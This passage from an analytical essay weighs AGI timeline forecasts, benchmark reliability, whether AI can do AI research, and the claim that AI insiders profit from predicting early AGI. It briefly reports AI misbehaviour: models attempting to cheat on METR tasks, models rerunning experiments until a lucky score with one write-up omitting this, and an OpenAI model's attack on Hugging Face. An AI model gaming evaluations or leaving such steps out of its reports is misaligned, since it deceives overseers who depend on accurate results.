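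Two days after the Riemann announcement, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, pointed out that no car can yet drive itself anywhere a person could, a limitation that success in mathematics does not address. Most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, he wrote, while developers have billions of hours of training data. Critics quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) replied that the teenager has had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars already carry customers. Both replies are fair, but 17 years is only about 150,000 hours, including sleep, so the machines still need thousands of times more experience than the teenager.

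Alexandr Wang, Meta's current AI chief, draws the opposite lesson from the proof. In Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he argues that raw intelligence was never the bottleneck in other fields, where models needed specialist knowledge, context and know-how. This is a large concession, because a system that learned on the job as people do would pick up context and know-how for itself. In June 2025 Patel called the lack of such continual learning a huge bottleneck. He still thinks it holds models back, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he expects superintelligence by 2030, because he thinks AI will soon be able to do the research that improves AI. If he is right, present methods only need to be good enough for AI to find better ones.

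### Test scores and useful work

The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most AI tests consist of tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. But in much office work, one task depends on another, goals change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result was any good. If tests leave this out, scores can rise much faster than usefulness, and anyone who extrapolates from the scores will predict transformative AI too early.

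Cheating makes the scores even harder to interpret. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports METR's estimates of the length of software task that the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours of human work when METR counted attempts at cheating as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) when it discarded them. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

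In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses records of real work inside AI companies instead of benchmark scores. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment in AI's favour, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The corresponding estimates based on benchmark scores are roughly six hours (41 times as long) and nine hours (33 times as long).

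Part of that gap comes from how the two sources measure time. METR's task lengths are based on how long a generally skilled programmer needs, and an expert in the particular field may be as much as ten times faster. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference would still leave a gap of three or four times, or about two doublings. OpenAI's own figure of 46% success on research tasks of two to four hours sounds far more impressive than 16 minutes, but the two are compatible because the 16-minute figure requires 80% success. Naam's stronger evidence is that the length of task AI could complete 80% of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts had implied, so the gap was widening.

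The best evidence against this view is the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI systems on real freelance projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark and reported a best automation rate of 2.5%. Within about a year, the best rate had risen to 41.3%, achieved by Claude Fable 5.2, while GPT-6 Astra reached about 21%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

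Useful ability is rising along with scores, but the scores may still exaggerate it. Freelance projects are more self-contained than most jobs, because a client has to be able to describe them in a brief and hand them to a stranger. Fable 5.2 also falls short on nearly three in five of these projects, so the client has to check everything. Even Patel, who expects superintelligence soon, says that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but cannot be his video editor.

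Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2025 estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. They cite a further finding that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns from AI. Returns would be disappointing if AI were weak, but also if AI were capable and firms had barely begun to use it.

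### How fast an economy can absorb AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect capable AI to spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that its large economic effects will take decades, as electricity's did, because organisations have to rearrange their work around a new technology before they gain much from it.

The economist Luis Garicano says in Mounk's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* that AI could help invent any number of cancer drugs, but each would still need years of clinical trials and regulatory approval. Economists call such steps weak links. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test and approve. If AI cut the discovery time to zero, the drug would arrive after seven years instead of ten, making the whole process only about 1.4 times as fast.

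Garicano thinks AI is probably as big a revolution as the industrial one, and doubts only the explosive growth that many people in Silicon Valley predict. His argument is about how slowly AI's effects will arrive after it is invented, so someone could accept all of it and still expect AGI in 2028. It is relevant to the date of transformative AI, which by definition requires a change in society.

Slow Boring's *Will A.I. take your job?* replies that economists rely too heavily on evidence from the 250 years since the Industrial Revolution began. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest, including fitting the machines into a business. AI that could also do that work would remove some of the delay, though clinical trials would still take years.

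The results of 2026 have little bearing on the argument about slow adoption. A proof or a test score shows what AI can do, and even the Remote Labor Index measures what AI could deliver to clients rather than what they buy. Software is the exception. In his keynote to a machine learning conference, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that the need to adapt had reached the AI community first. The claim that every industry adopts AI slowly is therefore too broad, but it remains plausible for medicine and other work that depends on regulators or physical trials.

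Narayanan also argued that no milestone in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. But he defends his view of AI as a normal technology only "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

### Whether AI can do AI research

Recursive self-improvement would also address the doubts about methods, because AI that could do research could look for whatever is missing. Patel concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but argues that AI research resembles mathematics in that a computer can check many of the results, for example by measuring how well a model predicts text held back from its training. Improvements also tend to be general. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, began as a better way to translate. Patel therefore thinks that AI that excels at AI research could make AI better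 at everything, and could produce as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that most of the difficulty is in choosing what to measure, since researchers have to turn vague goals into scores that a model cannot game. Patel answers that good measures exist, such as how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen. His answer is convincing for broad abilities, but less so for the judgement that research requires.

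*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI could manage a whole research project. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one that neither had seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Each AI had 3,000 hours of specialised chip time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. A generous reading would give Sol 35%, but its method made training much slower.

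Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and Sol's write-up did not mention this. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task, even though their training data probably included the human paper, so carrying out a known idea was evidently hard too.

Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research. Their comparison was demanding, though, because a published technique is a success picked from many attempts by many people. Most human teams with the same budget would probably not have matched it. The result may also soon be out of date, since Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, has already done more than twice as well as Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index.

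A second experiment also found that AI lacked judgement. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents two case studies in which agents had six days and a $3,000 budget to tackle the central question of an unpublished paper. The researchers who wrote that paper then reviewed the result. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but the reviewers scored their papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The reviewers may have been harsh on rival answers to their own questions, but the agents' reviews of their own drafts never recommended acceptance either. The agents also kept pursuing ideas that had failed.

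AI can speed up research without being able to do it alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, which staff used mainly as an assistant, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

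The 80% figure is very uncertain. Anthropic had most of the evidence that METR found most useful removed from the published report. The index also covers easily checked tasks, so it may overstate the real gain. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Garicano and Alex Imas in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

Even a modest speed-up matters to someone who expects full automation around 2040. Fourteen years of progress at the old pace would take seven at double the pace. Erdil gave his 2040 median three weeks after METR's report, so he presumably doubts that the faster pace will last, or that the index measures what full automation requires.

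Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, says in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) that he and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the likelihood of a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI finds ever more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of chips and data until perhaps ten years of progress take six months. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance of happening in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Kokotajlo also expects that today's limitations, such as the need for enormous amounts of data, would then disappear fairly quickly.

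Erdil's late date depends largely on his expectation that this feedback loop will not start soon. He gives a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, and his median date is 2040. Treating these as forecasts of the same event, which is only roughly right, gives a chance of about 10% a year until the end of 2028 and 4% a year after that. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the world needs a sensible plan whichever of their probabilities is right.

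### A word without a definite technology

*The Myth of AGI*, by a sociologist and a linguist (Hanna and Bender, 2025), argues that AGI has no precise meaning and does not refer to any particular technology that is about to appear. If nobody can say what would count as AGI, a predicted date for it has no clear meaning either. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said that he has no one-sentence definition of it. A leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined it precisely as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. But a very good advertising system might meet that definition, while a machine that surpassed every scientist could fall short of it if competition kept prices low.

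Hanna and Bender also have views about why companies like the term, but this argument does not depend on those views, because the term would be just as vague if no one using it had anything to sell.

A vague definition of AGI undermines late dates as much as early ones, since anyone who says that AGI is thirty years away must have some idea what it is. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue instead that AGI had a fairly stable meaning until people weakened it. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. A sceptic who calls the term meaningless cannot also claim that AGI is far off. The older definition does not guarantee a late date either, since Legg is among those who now give early ones.

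The dispute over whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI supports Hanna and Bender's complaint about the term. The best reply is to replace it with a specific test, as surveys do with HLMI and the Remote Labor Index does with freelance projects. Much of the disagreement remains even when forecasters do this. Kokotajlo and Erdil, for example, gave very different probabilities for the same event.

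## The argument that those who work on AI gain by calling it near

The incentive argument has three premises. Everyone who makes it draws a first conclusion from them, and some people add a second:

- P1: Early dates bring money, staff and influence to people who build or study AI.
- P2: Such gains change what people say.
- P3: Listeners cannot check the dates, partly because some of the evidence is secret.
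- C1: The dates these people publish are therefore earlier than the evidence warrants.
- C2: The breakthrough is therefore distant.

A greengrocer also gains by calling the peaches ripe, but customers can feel whether they are, and a greengrocer who exaggerates soon loses customers. Nobody can check a forecast for 2029 when it is made, which is why the argument needs its third premise.

Even if all three premises are true, C1 doesn't follow unless the incentives mostly favor early dates. If the same people also win respect or avoid regulation by sounding cautious, the two effects could cancel out, or even make the published dates too late. Much of the dispute since 2019 has been about this unstated premise.

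### Jessica Taylor's version

The researcher Jessica Taylor published the fullest early statement of the argument in 2019, in an essay whose title called early timelines a scam. She begins with an unnamed AI organisation that claimed AGI would probably arrive within 20 years. It also claimed that many of its reasons were secret and that publishing them would bring AGI even sooner. A colleague of Taylor's called this a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it.

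Taylor's first case is the Human Brain Project. Its founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that he would simulate a human brain within ten years, and the European Union gave the project 1.3 billion euros. Taylor says most observers considered it a failure years before the deadline. But nobody knows how much the EU would have given if Markram had predicted a simulation by 2050, so the case can't show that the early date attracted the money. Markram may also have believed his prediction.

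Japan's Fifth Generation project is better evidence. In 1982 the Japanese government began a programme, costing about $400 million, to create AI on computers that would carry out many logical steps in parallel. In 1992 The New York Times described the project's disappointing end and recalled how much it had once frightened the United States. American companies had formed a research consortium in Texas, and the Defense Department had begun a long programme that included tanks meant to navigate on their own. Some American computer scientists told the newspaper privately that colleagues had perhaps overstated the Japanese threat to get more money from Washington.

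That is close to an admission from inside the field, though it is anonymous and hedged. It also shows that a project's competitors can gain by exaggerating its prospects. The project's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, complained that outsiders had exaggerated its aims from the start.

Taylor also cites as evidence how AI researchers have treated their critics. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the methods then popular in AI, and he later recalled that his AI colleagues at MIT didn't dare to be seen having lunch with him. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, disagreed with Dreyfus but made a point of eating with him. Taylor saw something similar in 2018, when Marcus announced on Twitter that a pioneer of deep learning now seemed to share his doubts about it. LeCun and others replied that Marcus criticised the field without offering a solution. If critics must have a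 rival plan for AGI before they may speak, the discussion will include only people who have one.

But the second example fits the argument badly, because LeCun was telling the public at the time that truly intelligent machines were very far away. Zachary Lipton, a professor whom Taylor had also quoted, replied that she had left out some context and that he was considerably more sceptical of near-term AGI than Marcus was. Taylor added a note about this, and maintained that such habits keep early dates in circulation even if the people with those habits don't believe the dates.

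Several readers objected that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias towards late dates. In 2019 many AI professors thought the respectable view was that AGI was far off. They remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after the field had promised too much, and they feared another. A researcher could also say that AGI was far off but that narrower AI would transform industry, and so get most of the benefits of predicting an early date without the embarrassment. Taylor accepted that people were under pressure to hold mainstream opinions, including fairly late dates. But she cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years as a sign of how strong the opposite pressure had become.

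Other readers defended the secrecy. A physicist who saw how to build an atomic bomb before anyone had built one would have had good reason not to explain why it was possible. Likewise, a researcher who thinks that two known techniques would together produce AGI cannot justify an early date without revealing how to build it. One reader suggested that such a researcher could still publish a probability for each year and say how much of the forecast depended on undisclosed reasons.

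Another reader gave an example of outsiders assuming that insiders must know something. The official case for America's Space Shuttle didn't make sense, so the Soviet Union inferred that the shuttle had a secret purpose and built a copy to be ready for it.

These replies offer an honest reason for secrecy, but they don't refute P3, because the listener still can't check the claims. Companies withhold evidence too, as Anthropic did with METR's report on its models. P3 is weaker for claims about what AI can already do. Anyone with a computer can check a proof in Lean, and outsiders run many of the tests that companies quote. The step from today's results to a predicted date is harder to check.

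Taylor did not claim that most people in the field were consciously lying. She thought the people responsible for the distortion were unaware of most of it. Some readers therefore objected to calling sincere but biased reasoning a "scam". She also said she was not certain that AGI was more than 20 years away, so she did not rely on C2. Six years later, one participant in the discussion wrote that the people promoting AI in 2019, whatever their incentives, had been right that others were underrating it.

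### Whether warnings are advertising

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and, in a thread on X, accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that the people building AI really believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%.

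Many critics still thought it was marketing. *Domedagen är AI-branschens bästa säljargument*, a column in Dagens PS, pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of more than $2 trillion, and asked who gained when one of its researchers put a figure on the end of the world. If fear sells AI, early forecasts do too, because a warning like Coxon's that AI could kill everyone by 2030 implies that it could be extremely capable by then.

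The better versions of this argument do not accuse anyone of lying. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement, whether or not its author intends it. Investors putting up enormous sums want the most powerful technology in history, and a technology that might end history would be that powerful. Richard Seymour makes a similar case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), using Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that both feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but he objects that the danger becomes a reason to build the technology, because conscientious people feel they must develop it before reckless people do.

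In 2019 OpenAI withheld its model GPT-2 as too dangerous for general release, but later released it without disaster. The columnist Parmy Olson recalls this in The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, and suspects a similar marketing motive behind Anthropic's decision in spring 2026 to restrict its Mythos model. She also cites research going back to the 1940s that found admitting a weakness can make an argument more persuasive, especially to sceptical people. But Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems, a much more concrete danger than any Olson mentions for GPT-2. She concedes that it is hard to judge the warnings without access to the model.

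Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, called the restriction "fear-based marketing", according to Fast Company Middle East. His own company, OpenAI, has faced a similar charge. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) examines an unsettling story in the system card for GPT-4, the document in which OpenAI described the model's testing and failures. The card left out the human prompts and interventions that helped produce the behaviour. The article suggests that companies, which publish such cards voluntarily, may make a product sound scarier than it is because no advertisement could work better. This is the most specific evidence for the marketing theory, because anyone can compare what happened with what OpenAI published, though it doesn't show why OpenAI left those details out.

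Contrary to this theory, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz thinks the warnings hurt AI companies. In Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*, he points out that politicians responded to the Anthropic researchers by calling for hearings and pauses, just when the companies needed fast growth to justify their valuations. If this was marketing, he writes, it was a massive failure. His view has some support in a March 2026 poll cited by Fast Company Middle East, in which 57% of respondents said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. The magazine attributes this partly to statements by the industry's own leaders.

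Both sides may be right about different audiences. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a discussion among TechCrunch editors, Kirsten Korosec argued that today's investors may value a company more highly because its models seem dangerous. Voters and regulators react differently. Her colleague Sean O'Kane doubted that the recent incidents were publicity. He thought an OpenAI model's attack on the software site Hugging Face made the company look as if it did not fully understand its own models.

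A company can also advertise the power of its AI without mentioning extinction. In 2024 Musk was the only head of a Big Tech firm who said explicitly that AI threatened humanity's existence, though all of these firms stood to gain from excitement about AI. If talk of doom were good advertising, more of them would presumably have used it. Predicting that transformative AI will arrive soon and bring abundance appeals to the same investors and worries fewer voters.

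The marketing theory can also explain almost anything a company says, since both reassurance and alarm can be read as sales pitches. When Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk agreed within a day, the Dagens PS columnist found their sudden agreement suspicious as well. The columnist may have been right, since a slowdown that binds everyone protects whoever is ahead, but the theory can't help a listener decide which statements to believe if it fits all of them.

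### Who gains from which date

P1 is true of many people, but people can also gain by predicting later dates. The table lists the main gains on each side.

| Who | Gains from an early date | Gains from a late date |
|---|---|---|
| Lab leaders | Capital, recruits, access to governments | Less pressure for strict rules, fewer missed deadlines |
| Staff with shares | A higher share price | Less public hostility to their employer |
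| Safety charities | Urgency, and so donations | Credibility with sceptical donors |
| Academics | Grants and advisory work | Respectability, protection from another funding collapse |
| Critics with books or rival methods | A bigger threat to write about | Readers, and money for their own methods |
| Firms that dislike regulation | Attention moves from present harms to future ones | Strict rules look premature |
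| Governments | Support for spending on a race | A reason to put off difficult laws |

Lab leaders gain the most from early dates, and their gain is the easiest to calculate. According to the writer Cory Doctorow, quoted in Willison (2025), AI companies promise investors that AI will do people's jobs, and that employers will keep half of the saved salaries and pay the other half to the AI company. How much that promise is worth today depends heavily on when it comes true. Suppose that AI able to do most office work would be worth $1 trillion to its owner on the day it arrived, and that investors want a return of 15% a year. They should pay about $658 billion for it now if it is three years away, but only $123 billion, less than a fifth as much, if it is fifteen years away.

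A date can also be too early to help a company raise money. A company that promises AGI within a year will soon have to deliver it, and may struggle to explain why it needs another decade of investment. The most profitable date is probably a few years off, near enough to excite investors but far enough away that the company still needs their money. Many lab leaders do give such dates, but people who honestly thought AGI was a few years off would give them too.

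Staff with shares gain for the same reason as their employers, though the value of their shares also depends on the company avoiding bans and boycotts. An employee who warns the public and then resigns may give up much of that gain. But there are other rewards, and Kantrowitz mentions podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at groups that lobby against the AI companies. He adds that these rewards don't make the warnings wrong.

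Safety charities need donors to believe that the danger is real and fairly near. One reply to Taylor argued that nonprofits and universities have even more reason than businesses to call a technology dangerous, because they sell advice, and people want more advice when they are worried. But a charity can have an honest reason to focus on early dates without thinking them likely. If AGI comes in 2029, few people will have had time to work on its dangers, so an extra year of work will probably do more good than if AGI comes in 2060. A charity might therefore plan mainly for 2029 while giving it only a 20% chance, and outsiders could easily mistake its spending for a forecast.

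Critics also have something at stake, though this gets less attention. The endorsements in the publisher's sample of Bender and Hanna's book recommend it to readers who want protection from Big Tech's hype, and such a book would sell poorly if everyone thought the hype was justified. Marcus's case for funding hybrid systems is stronger if language models fall short. This doesn't show that these critics are wrong or insincere, but anyone who discounts Altman's dates because he gains from them should, to be consistent, also discount some of the late dates.

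The AI industry has far more money at stake than its critics do. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in April 2026, vastly more than any book about AI hype will earn. But what people say depends on their own stake, not the industry's total. A critic who lives on a newsletter may have more of their income tied to when transformative AI arrives than a salaried engineer does.

Independent people can also promote early dates without being paid. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, complains that campaigners who wanted to slow AI down gave its makers free publicity by saying that AGI was imminent. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, studied company websites, the writings and interviews of prominent Silicon Valley figures, and New York Times articles, and found that a media frenzy and a few privileged promoters together drove the excitement about chatbots. Companies therefore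 benefit from many early dates that they neither gave nor paid for, so the fact that a company profits from a prediction does not necessarily mean that profit motivated it.

Firms that want to avoid regulation could claim either that powerful AI is near or that it is far off. The simpler tactic is to say that it is far off and that strict laws can wait. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, thinks AI companies found a better one. While tobacco companies used to ask for more research into the harm their products were doing, he argues, AI companies talk about future catastrophes. In his view, this makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and makes the companies look like the only people able to control what they build.

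Kayser-Bril's evidence is largely about timing. A 2021 European Commission document on AI didn't list the collapse of society among the risks, but in September 2023 the Commission's president repeated the industry's warning about extinction, and a few months later she pushed for a weaker AI Act. He also says that executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023, including Musk, did not observe one themselves. But ChatGPT came out between the 2021 document and the president's warning, which gave politicians a separate reason to think about more powerful AI. The executives' failure to pause is also weak evidence, since a company that sincerely wanted everyone to stop might still refuse to stop alone. Kayser-Bril doubts that there was any secret plan and thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story was effective.

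Governments gain from early dates when they want money or powers for a race. The Pentagon gained in this way from the Fifth Generation project. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of AGI now makes the race look inevitable, and that this gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the effects AI already has.

The belief that transformative AI is near can help a lab leader raise capital, but it can also attract government interest that leads the company to lose control of its product. In Marcus's account, officials who had heard that AI would decide the nation's future became so eager to have it that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, turned on Amodei for refusing to allow its use in mass surveillance and in drones that operate without human control.

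P1 is therefore true of lab leaders and some others who give early dates. It isn't true of everyone in the field, because some academics, critics and companies gain more from late dates. The table doesn't show how, if at all, these gains affect people's forecasts, so that question needs other evidence.

### A contract that rewarded AGI

For nearly seven years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft gave both companies a direct financial stake in whether AGI had been achieved. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI" technology. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights to its technology would end (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

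The companies then had to decide what would count as AGI, because the definition in OpenAI's Charter was much too vague for a contract with billions of dollars at stake. The leaked $100 billion profit test came from their 2023 agreement, and the sum was reportedly the maximum profit due to early investors. The test was demanding for a company that was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, as The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* pointed out.

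OpenAI also seems to have had an easier route. Nolan (2025) reports in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* that until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would use a high-performing model to declare AGI prematurely. The worry had some basis, since Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal's sources, reports that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Some Microsoft executives had considered the clause arbitrary and unenforceable from the start, but Microsoft was far behind in AI in 2019 and accepted it.

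The two companies' opinions matched their interests. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Microsoft rift hinges on how smart AI can get* reports that Altman and other OpenAI executives thought they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. The incentive argument predicts both OpenAI's confidence and Nadella's doubt. But people who believe that AGI is near are also more likely to found a company to build it and to insist on such a clause, so their belief may have come before the incentive. Microsoft's interests were also mixed, because it owned a large part of OpenAI, which a convincing claim to AGI might have made more valuable.

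In October 2025 the companies changed the terms. OpenAI (2025) announced that a panel of independent experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even if they counted as AGI. OpenAI would share 20% of its revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, so it still had a good reason to want AGI declared early, but it could no longer bring that about on its own.

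The companies removed the clause six months later. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, the payments continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft also gave up its exclusive rights. According to a person familiar with its position, cited in *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (The Irish Times, 2026), Microsoft did so in exchange for certainty and no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause.

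Microsoft was no better able than other outsiders to check whether AGI was near, but it had lawyers and something to bargain with. It first got a panel to do the checking, then arranged for its income not to depend on the answer. Ordinary listeners can't do this, so P3 describes their position better than a large investor's.

Brockman said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI a little more than four months after the clause ended. His claim could no longer free the company from paying Microsoft, so that incentive cannot explain it. OpenAI still had broader incentives, since it hoped to sell shares to the public. The end of the clause may even have made the claim easier to make, because no panel would examine it and Microsoft had no reason to sue. OpenAI never formally declared AGI while it stood to gain from doing so under the contract, which suggests that the risk of a challenge can deter a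 company from exaggerating even when the reward is large.

### Why a biased date can still be near

People who infer C2 from C1 commit the genetic fallacy, which is to treat the origin of a belief as evidence that the belief is false. The premises of the incentive argument are only about why people name early dates, so they could all be true whether AGI arrives in 2030 or never.

Suppose that lab leaders predict AGI in 2029 but would say 2034 if they had no financial interest in the answer. C1 is then true, and the published date is five years too early. A listener who corrects for this should expect AGI in 2034, which is still soon enough to matter to anyone choosing a career or writing a law. The incentive argument doesn't justify adding another 26 years and expecting AGI in 2060, because it gives the direction of the error but not its size.

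One reader made this point to Taylor with the phrase "reversed stupidity is not intelligence". If business leaders are foolish about AGI, the reader argued, that is a reason to ignore them and consult better sources, not to believe the opposite of what they say. Taylor replied that she was not arguing that the opposite must be right. But she had acknowledged that she would have written the essay very differently, or not at all, if she had seen merit in the technical arguments for early AGI. Her doubts about the technology came first, and she used incentives to explain why other people did not share them.

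Many people who accept C2 probably reason in the same order. Marcus criticises the companies' motives, but he bases his late date for transformative AI on the weaknesses of language models. Judging whether he is right about the date therefore requires examining those weaknesses.

It is sometimes reasonable to consider the source of a claim. If Altman says that AGI is near and gives no reasons, a listener has only his word, which is weaker evidence because he profits from being believed. His motives matter much less if he publishes a test result that others can repeat. The incentive argument is therefore strongest against bare assertions and claims about secret results, and weakest against forecasts with published reasoning.

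When Coxon resigned, Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejected the idea that AI might wipe out humanity within five years. But he valued Coxon's account of what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking, since Coxon had worked at the two companies for about three years in total. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* cautioned left-leaning critics who had dismissed the warning as a scare tactic. It called the probabilities of extinction largely invented, but considered the developers credible when they described systems that cheated and did things nobody had intended.

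## Exaggeration, self-deception and selection

In March 2025 two academics gave different reasons why the heads of AI companies expected AGI much sooner than most university researchers did (Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'*). Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt thought that the companies had made big investments that "have to pay off", and that their alarming claims were a way to make everyone else dependent on them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies.

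If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the companies' dates could be far too early even if everyone who gave them was sincere. P2 of the incentive argument (that gains change what people say) would then be false, but C1 (that the published dates are earlier than the evidence warrants) could still be true. How a listener should correct a date therefore depends on why it is too early.

It could happen in at least four ways. Deliberate exaggeration is naming an earlier date than one believes. Motivated reasoning is sincerely reaching the conclusion one would like to be true, so that the belief itself is too early. Selection into the field happens when people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to make a career of it. Selection of who gets heard happens when people with early dates speak, publish and attract reporters more than colleagues with later ones. Each of these leaves a different trace:

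| Cause of early dates | What it predicts that the others do not | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate exaggeration | The same person gives a later date in private than in public | Anonymous answers, or rewards for accuracy |
| Motivated reasoning | A person's private date moves later once they no longer gain from an early one | A method fixed in advance, or a judge with nothing to gain |
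| Selection into the field | People held their early dates before they joined, and keep them if they leave | Asking equally well-informed people outside the field |
| Selection of who gets heard | Colleagues whom nobody quotes give later dates than those who appear in the news | Surveying the whole group |

People who leave the field are more informative about the effect of incentives than people who join it. Someone who joins an AI company gains a stake and learns a great deal at the same time, so either could explain a change in when they expect transformative AI. Someone who leaves and sells their shares loses the stake but keeps most of the knowledge.

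Anonymity removes the reward for exaggerating, but it can't change what people sincerely believe or who chose to work in the field. Rewards for accuracy also have a weakness. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, warns that people with stakes in AI companies may try to move the odds on prediction markets, where traders bet on future events. If few people are trading, a rich company could treat its losses there as cheap advertising.

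### Forecasts made for an audience

Showing that someone is exaggerating would require both the date they give in public and the date they believe in private, and few people supply both. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey on a related subject, offers an indirect test. Experts estimated how likely it was that digital minds, meaning computers with subjective experience, would exist by 2040. They also guessed their own group's median answer, and part of their pay depended on the accuracy of that guess. Among AI research and policy experts, the median answer was 50%, but the average guess was 32%.

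If these experts habitually talked up digital minds in public, their colleagues should have believed them and guessed too high, but they guessed too low. However, the survey may have attracted people who expect digital minds unusually early, in which case 32% could have been a fair guess about the profession as a whole. Experts may also be more reluctant to talk about conscious computers than about AGI, which now has respectable backers and a lot of funding.

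Economists have studied more thoroughly how publicity affects forecasts, because growth forecasters learn every year whether they were right. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) showed that forecasters who agree completely about the future can still have good reason to publish different numbers.

In their model, a forecaster's pay falls with the square of the error and rises with publicity, which is split among those who named the correct figure. If employers pay only for accuracy, everyone publishes the expected value. If they pay only for publicity, forecasters spread out until every figure is equally profitable to name. Suppose that 100 forecasters compete for publicity worth $1 million. Forty of them name an outcome that has a 40% chance, so each has a 40% chance of winning $25,000, which is worth $10,000 on average. Five name an outcome that has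 a 5% chance, so each has a 5% chance of winning $200,000, which is also worth $10,000 on average. Those five can expect to earn as much as the forty, even though they think their forecast is 95% likely to be wrong.

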